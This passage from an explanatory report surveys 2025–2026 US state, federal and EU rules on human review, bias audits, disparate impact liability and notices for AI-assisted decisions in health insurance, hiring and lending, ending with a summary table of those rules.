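Records like these would have resolved many of the questions in the Workday case. The attorney general can demand Earnest's raw data on Massachusetts consumers to check the company's compliance, whereas Mobley's lawyers have had to argue over who controls the applicants' records. But the state has agreed not to disclose the confidential information from its investigation, so borrowers may not learn much more than what is in the settlement document.

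### Who enforces the rules

Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* presents the Earnest settlement as an example of states acting while federal enforcement shrinks. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to pull back from disparate impact enforcement. Even before that, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, had never brought its own lawsuit over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). It had only filed a brief supporting Mobley.

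The Earnest settlement was not based on a lack of human review either. It requires the company to train and monitor any underwriters who exercise discretion, but not to have a person review the models' refusals. The Labor Department's case over bulk claim denials came closer to addressing the issue, but it ended without a finding on how the claims were assessed. The patients suing Cigna and UnitedHealth can challenge the lack of clinical review because their health plans promised such review. A job applicant usually has no contract with the employer, let alone one promising that a person will read her application.

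## What the rules require of reviewers, tests and notices

A law may require human judgement even where no contract promises it. Other laws make companies test their software, hold them liable for unequal results, or give people a right to a notice and an appeal. Many of these rules changed in 2026, and some of the strictest do not apply to the decisions with the best-documented failures.

### Laws that reserve denials for clinicians

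California acted first with SB 1120, which since 1 January 2025 has barred health insurers from relying solely on AI or other algorithms to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. According to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026), only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make the final decision. The software must take account of the patient's own medical history. The insurer must review the software periodically and let state agencies inspect it.

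Four more states passed related laws in 2025. Arizona requires a health care provider to review a request independently before the insurer denies it. Nebraska bars insurers from denying care solely on the basis of AI output and makes them disclose their use of AI. Maryland requires AI tools to factor in the patient's history and circumstances. Texas has the strictest rule of the four. Insurers there may use AI for administrative support and fraud detection but not to decide that care is medically unnecessary.

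Most of these laws would forbid the insurer in the broken-hip case from issuing the model's refusal without human review, but they are much weaker against nominal review. If the insurer has a physician read the model's three-line summary and click "agree", it can argue that the model was not the sole means of denial because a licensed physician made the final decision. Cigna's doctors also signed their denials. A law that specifies who must decide, but not what that person must read, allows a physician to deny the claim without opening the file and seeing page 31.

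A court may consider how a doctor reviewed a claim, not just whether the doctor signed the decision. Judge Drozd did this when he let the Cigna patients' lawsuit proceed under a California law that allows only clinicians to make such denials. But he relied on an allegation about how fast the doctors worked, which became public only because journalists obtained internal records. State inspectors who examine an insurer's software under SB 1120 won't necessarily find out how its doctors use it. They would learn more from a log of which documents each reviewer opened and for how long.

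Arizona requires independent review, which gives a patient a better argument, because a reviewer who only clicks "agree" has arguably not reviewed the case independently. The Texas law has a different weakness, in that a language model that summarizes a forty-page file and leaves out one page could count as administrative support, even if the physician reads only the summary before refusing.

Many patients fall outside these state laws. Most workers with employer coverage are in self-funded plans, where the employer pays the claims itself. KFF expects federal law to override state rules on AI in claims review for those plans. Federal rules require a "full and fair" review of each claim, but regulators have not yet explained what that means when AI is involved.

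Since January 2024, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage plans to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. A health professional with relevant expertise must review any denial based on medical necessity. Under Medicare's February 2024 guidance, a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending a patient's nursing care. That would prohibit a coordinator from stopping payment just because the stay predicted by nH Predict had ended. It would not clearly prevent her from using the prediction to choose the date of the next review, which can also shorten a stay. In late 2024, officials proposed requiring plans to provide services equitably whether people or automated systems made the decisions, but they left this requirement out of the final rule in April 2025.

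The insurers' 2025 pledge to have medical professionals review clinical denials adds little to these laws. It is voluntary, and it covers prior authorization, whereas Cigna used PxDx on claims after treatment. A company could also meet the pledge by having a medical professional quickly sign each denial.

### Stricter tests in Colorado and California

Colorado's definition of meaningful human review, described at the start, deals with the signature problem much better because it requires the reviewer to consider the primary evidence. But Colorado requires this review only when a person requests it after a refusal, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

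The state's draft regulations from August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would go further. Whenever feasible, the reviewer should be someone who did not make the original decision and does not report to the person who did. Management could not steer the result, and the company would have to protect the reviewer from retaliation. The company also could not use automated decision-making technology to assist the review. This ban might not cover a language model used only to summarise the file, because the act excludes such tools from its definition of the technology. Protection against relying on the summary alone would then depend on the duty to consider primary evidence.

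Businesses object to this level of detail. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that the act requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. But the act also requires the reviewer to consider the evidence. His objection to requiring that the reviewer be independent of the original decision-maker is stronger, because the act's definition does not mention independence.

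These requirements would not help most people whom a health insurer refuses. The act exempts organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, including health plans, except in their employment decisions. It also treats insurers as compliant in their insurance business if they are subject to Colorado's separate law on insurers' data and algorithms. The act would therefore give the woman with the broken hip no right to a meaningful review, although nominal review is better documented in health insurance than in any other sector the act names.

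Colorado's revised draft of October 2026 would also make it easier to prove that a score affected a decision. According to Crenshaw, the state would presume that an output materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it was consistent with the result. If software scores an applicant at 35 out of 100 and the recruiter who saw the score rejects her, the employer would have to show that the score did not materially influence the rejection, which it could do with evidence of an independent review, recorded at the time.

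Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation and penalises accuracy, since a careful recruiter will often agree with a good tool. He is right that agreement alone proves little. But only the employer has the records, and if it fails to rebut the presumption, it just has to give the applicant a notice and a chance of review. An employer whose recruiters write down their own judgement before they see the score would have little trouble rebutting it.

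California's privacy regulations on automated decisions cover a system only if the business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. The nurse with two hundred cases would fail this test as written. But the business first judges whether its own reviewers pass, and it has a reason to say they do because it then avoids the notices and appeals.

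Even if an employer honestly met California's test of human involvement, some failures would go uncorrected. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people read every résumé and still followed biased recommendations. An employer whose recruiters did the same could pass the test and have no further duties to its applicants under these regulations.

### New York City's bias audits

Testing a tool's overall results can reveal patterns that a reviewer of single files misses. New York City has required such a test for hiring software since July 2023, under Local Law 144. An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

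The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group, the same measure that Eightfold's researchers used. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group scoring above the median. The calculation covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them, but not age or disability. The audit would therefore not have tested the age claim against Workday.

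The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.75 must publish it but can keep using the tool, though the figure could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit. A ratio close to 1 can also hide a real effect. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo clearly favoured White names. Because it accepted nearly everyone, the ratio for Black-named candidates was still about 0.98, which few employers would worry about.

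The law covers language models that produce a score, classification or recommendation, but it might not cover written summaries. The city's rules also apply only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other single factor, or lets it overrule people's conclusions. An employer can decide for itself that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several and publish nothing, so outsiders can't tell whether it has broken the law.

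Many seem to have done this. In a 2024 study, researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the research institute Data & Society checked 391 employers and found published audits for 18 and notices for 13. They could not conclude that the rest had broken the rules, because some may not have used a covered tool.

Official checks were not much better at finding violations. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's consumer protection department had received only two complaints about such tools in the first two years of enforcement. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, three-quarters did not reach the right place. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. A system that depends on complaints was likely to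 miss violations, because rejected applicants rarely know that software scored them.

If the city enforced the law properly, the audits could expose recommendations that consistently favour one race. They would not detect a model that prefers the last résumé it reads, or résumés written by one AI company's product, unless that preference also produced a racial or gender gap. California gives employers a broader incentive to test, because its employment regulations, in force since October 2025, make evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim. A company that keeps its tests secret, as Workday has, would find it harder to benefit from this rule.

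### Bank guidance that leaves out generative AI

Banks have tested their models for much longer than employers have. In 2011 US regulators issued guidance on model risk, the danger of losses or bad decisions from models that are wrong or misused. The regulators asked banks to review each model at least once a year, get evidence of how vendors had developed their products, and plan for a vendor's failure.

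The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The new version covers statistical models and other non-generative AI, including the predictive models that score borrowers. It excludes language models and the agents built on them because, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), "Generative AI and agentic AI models are novel and rapidly evolving."

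This has some merit. Guidance written around the models of early 2026 would already look dated, and a test designed for a credit score may be meaningless for a paragraph of text. The old guidance also fit poorly, because it defined a model as something that turns data into quantitative estimates. That definition arguably already excluded a language model that reads a payslip or drafts a refusal letter. But novelty is a good reason to test a system before using it on borrowers, and the agencies offered no substitute.

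In the earlier example of the misread payslip, the guidance would cover the predictive model, which worked correctly, but not the language model whose error caused the refusal. A prudent bank would still check the extracted figures.

Banks should still apply their general risk management and governance practices to generative AI, according to *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. Regulators can still act against violations of law, or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. In April the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic models.

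The new guidance is less strict even for the models it covers. It sets no schedule for validation and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC says that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism. Even a yearly review would be too infrequent for a language model, since the racial gap that Bowen and colleagues found in GPT-4 Turbo's loan approvals grew markedly within three months.

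### Unequal results in lending

A lender has more reason to test for unequal results if it could be liable for them. For almost fifty years, the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act recognised liability for disparate impact. Suppose a lender required applicants to have lived at the same address for two years, and this rule excluded twice as many Black applicants as White ones. The lender could defend the rule by showing that it met a legitimate business need, but would still lose if another rule could meet that need with less unequal results.

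The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the effects test from Regulation B in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. The regulation now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for the test. Lenders still may not use a neutral factor as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic with the intention of favouring or disadvantaging people, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* notes. The duty to give reasons in an adverse action notice is unchanged.

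The bureau bases its case on the wording of the credit act, which prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The Supreme Court said in a 2015 housing case that an anti-discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions and not just to the mindset of the people acting. The credit act's prohibition does not obviously refer to consequences. The bureau concluded that matching the regulation to the text mattered more than people's long reliance on the old interpretation.

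The legislative history supports the opponents. NCLC, a consumer law group, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that Congress modelled the credit act on employment law, where the Supreme Court had recognised disparate impact in 1971. The Senate and House reports on the act mention the idea, and Congress later amended the act several times without rejecting it. This is strong evidence of what Congress expected, but judges who give more weight to a law's words than to committee reports may not accept it.

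The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in May 2026 to have the rule set aside. It argues that the rule conflicts with the act, that the bureau's cost-benefit analysis was inadequate, and that 32 days was too short for public comment. The bureau still received more than 60,000 comments. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues. Separately, a borrower could ask a judge to reject the bureau's reading of the act, since courts no longer have to defer to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws.

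Disparate impact claims remain possible under other laws. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and home improvement loans, although the federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation on such claims. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, borrowers must rely on state law. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws, and Massachusetts had already reached its settlement with Earnest. A lender that uses the same biased language model for mortgages and car loans could therefore face a federal disparate impact claim over the mortgages but not the car loans.

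For language models, the change matters most when an influence on a decision is hidden and unintended. Two of the models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested approved formally written loan applications more often. If immigrants were less likely to write formally, this preference could produce unequal results by national origin that nobody at the lender intended. The old test could have covered those results without the evidence of intent that the new one would require.

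The legal outcome is less certain when a model responds to race itself, as GPT-4 Turbo did. Treating people differently by race is still illegal, but a lender might argue that it could not have intended a difference it didn't know about. If courts accepted that argument, a lender that never tested its model would be safer than one that tested it and found a problem.

### Colorado's law in December 2026

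The dispute over Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, also centred on disparate impact. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, which was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. The Justice Department moved to join the case, arguing that requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that a judge paused enforcement on 27 April.

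The legislature then replaced the law. The new act, signed on 14 May, imposes no duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which makes many of xAI's claims moot, according to the National Law Review. The act focuses on notices, corrections and human review, and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Existing state discrimination laws still apply, and using automated technology is not a defence under them.

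The details depend on regulations that the attorney general must adopt by the same date. The attorney general's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* records that the first formal draft appeared on 11 August. A revised draft followed on 6 October. At a public hearing on 26 October, the privacy group EPIC asked for stronger rules and the Chamber of Commerce asked for lighter ones.

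Under the act, a company has 30 days after an unfavourable decision to describe in plain language what it decided and what role the technology played. The person can then ask for the tool's name, version and developer and for the kinds and sources of data it used, and can have factual errors corrected. A man whose file wrongly records a dismissal, for example, could have the entry corrected and the decision reconsidered, but the act does not require a score or prediction to be corrected.

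The act itself does not require the company to explain why it refused, but the August draft of the regulations would. A company would have to give its specific principal reasons, and citing "internal standards" would not be enough. If a reason rested on an inference, the notice would have to identify the inference and the data behind it. The draft gives the example of an applicant rejected because of assumptions about her socioeconomic status, based on her location and employment history.

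In the earlier example, a woman was refused a loan because of her postcode. A notice that gave her income as the reason would break the draft rule, but the lender would discover this only by rerunning her file, which the act doesn't expressly require. Companies must keep records for three years. These records may include version numbers and logs of changes to the system, but the act doesn't mention prompts.

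Applicants can't sue under the act. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before taking action, if correction is possible. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general's department has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee, or two days a week. With so little staff time, the department is more likely to catch a company that sends no notices than one that sends plausible but false ones.

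Congress could also override the state. The Trump administration has recommended a federal law that would displace "cumbersome" state AI rules but preserve states' general powers to protect consumers and prevent fraud.

### California's notices and appeals

Businesses must also comply with California's regulations on automated decisions from 1 January 2027. These require more before the decision than Colorado's act does. By the time it collects the data, a business must tell people what kind of output the system produces, how it uses that output, what role a person plays and what happens to anyone who opts out. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the business must then offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

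The regulations have large gaps. They cover jobs, lending, housing, education and health care, but do not list insurance or public benefits. They apply only to businesses that meet a threshold, such as annual revenue of about $28 million or data on 100,000 consumers or households. Employers also don't have to offer an opt-out or appeal for a hiring tool that only assesses people's ability to do the job, if it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. That exception could cover a great deal of résumé screening, and employers would first judge for themselves whether their tools qualify.

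After a decision, a person can ask how the system processed her information and what output it produced. This would help an applicant who suspects that a score led to her rejection, though it would not reveal why a language model produced that output.

### Europe's delayed duties

The EU's AI Act classifies many of the same uses as high-risk. Its list includes software that screens job applicants, assesses people's creditworthiness, evaluates risk and sets prices for life and health insurance, or helps public authorities decide who gets essential benefits. It does not list private insurers' decisions on claims, so a European counterpart of PxDx might not count as high-risk.

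These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027. Until then, people in the EU can rely on existing data protection law, including the limits on automated decisions that the Court of Justice applied to SCHUFA's credit scores.

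The act's duties, once they apply, will address nominal review more directly than most US rules do. A developer must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can interpret and override its output and stay aware of automation bias, which the act names. The organisation using the system must give those people the necessary training, authority and support. These duties don't guarantee that a recruiter has time to open each file, but a regulator could reasonably ask how someone with two hundred cases a day was supposed to exercise oversight.

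Developers must test their systems for accuracy and examine their data for bias. Organisations that use the systems must generally keep the automatic logs for at least six months. These logs would help an investigator trace an invented record or a misread document. A person significantly affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

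Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their developers change the design significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply even without such a change. A vendor could therefore have a reason to release a hiring tool before December 2027 and avoid major changes afterwards. Vendors that build on language models may find it difficult to avoid such changes, because the companies that host those models keep replacing them.

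| Rule | Sector | Main demand | In force | Covers language models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rule | Health insurance for older Americans | Individual assessment; a health professional reviews medical denials | January 2024 | Yes |
| California SB 1120 | Health insurance | A licensed clinician makes the final decision on medical necessity | 1 January 2025 | Yes |
| Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas laws | Health insurance | Varies, from limits on the tool's inputs to a ban on denials by AI | Passed in 2025 | Yes, though Texas allows administrative support |
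| New York City Local Law 144 | Hiring | Yearly bias audit, published summary and notice | July 2023 | Yes, if they score, classify or recommend and the employer relies heavily on the output |
| US bank guidance on model risk | Banking | Validation and monitoring of models; not enforceable | 17 April 2026 | No |
| Federal credit regulation, as amended | Credit | No intentional discrimination; specific reasons for refusal | Amendment: 21 July 2026 | Yes |
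| Colorado SB 26-189 | Hiring, credit, public benefits and others; most insurers' coverage decisions exempt | Notice, correction and human review on request | 1 January 2027 | Yes, except tools that only summarise or organise |
| California privacy regulations | Hiring, lending, housing, education and health care | Notice, access, and an opt-out or appeal | 1 January 2027 | Yes, if no person is meaningfully involved |
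| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Hiring, credit, life and health insurance pricing, public benefits | Testing, logs, trained oversight and explanations | 2 December 2027, under the delay agreed in May 2026 | Yes |
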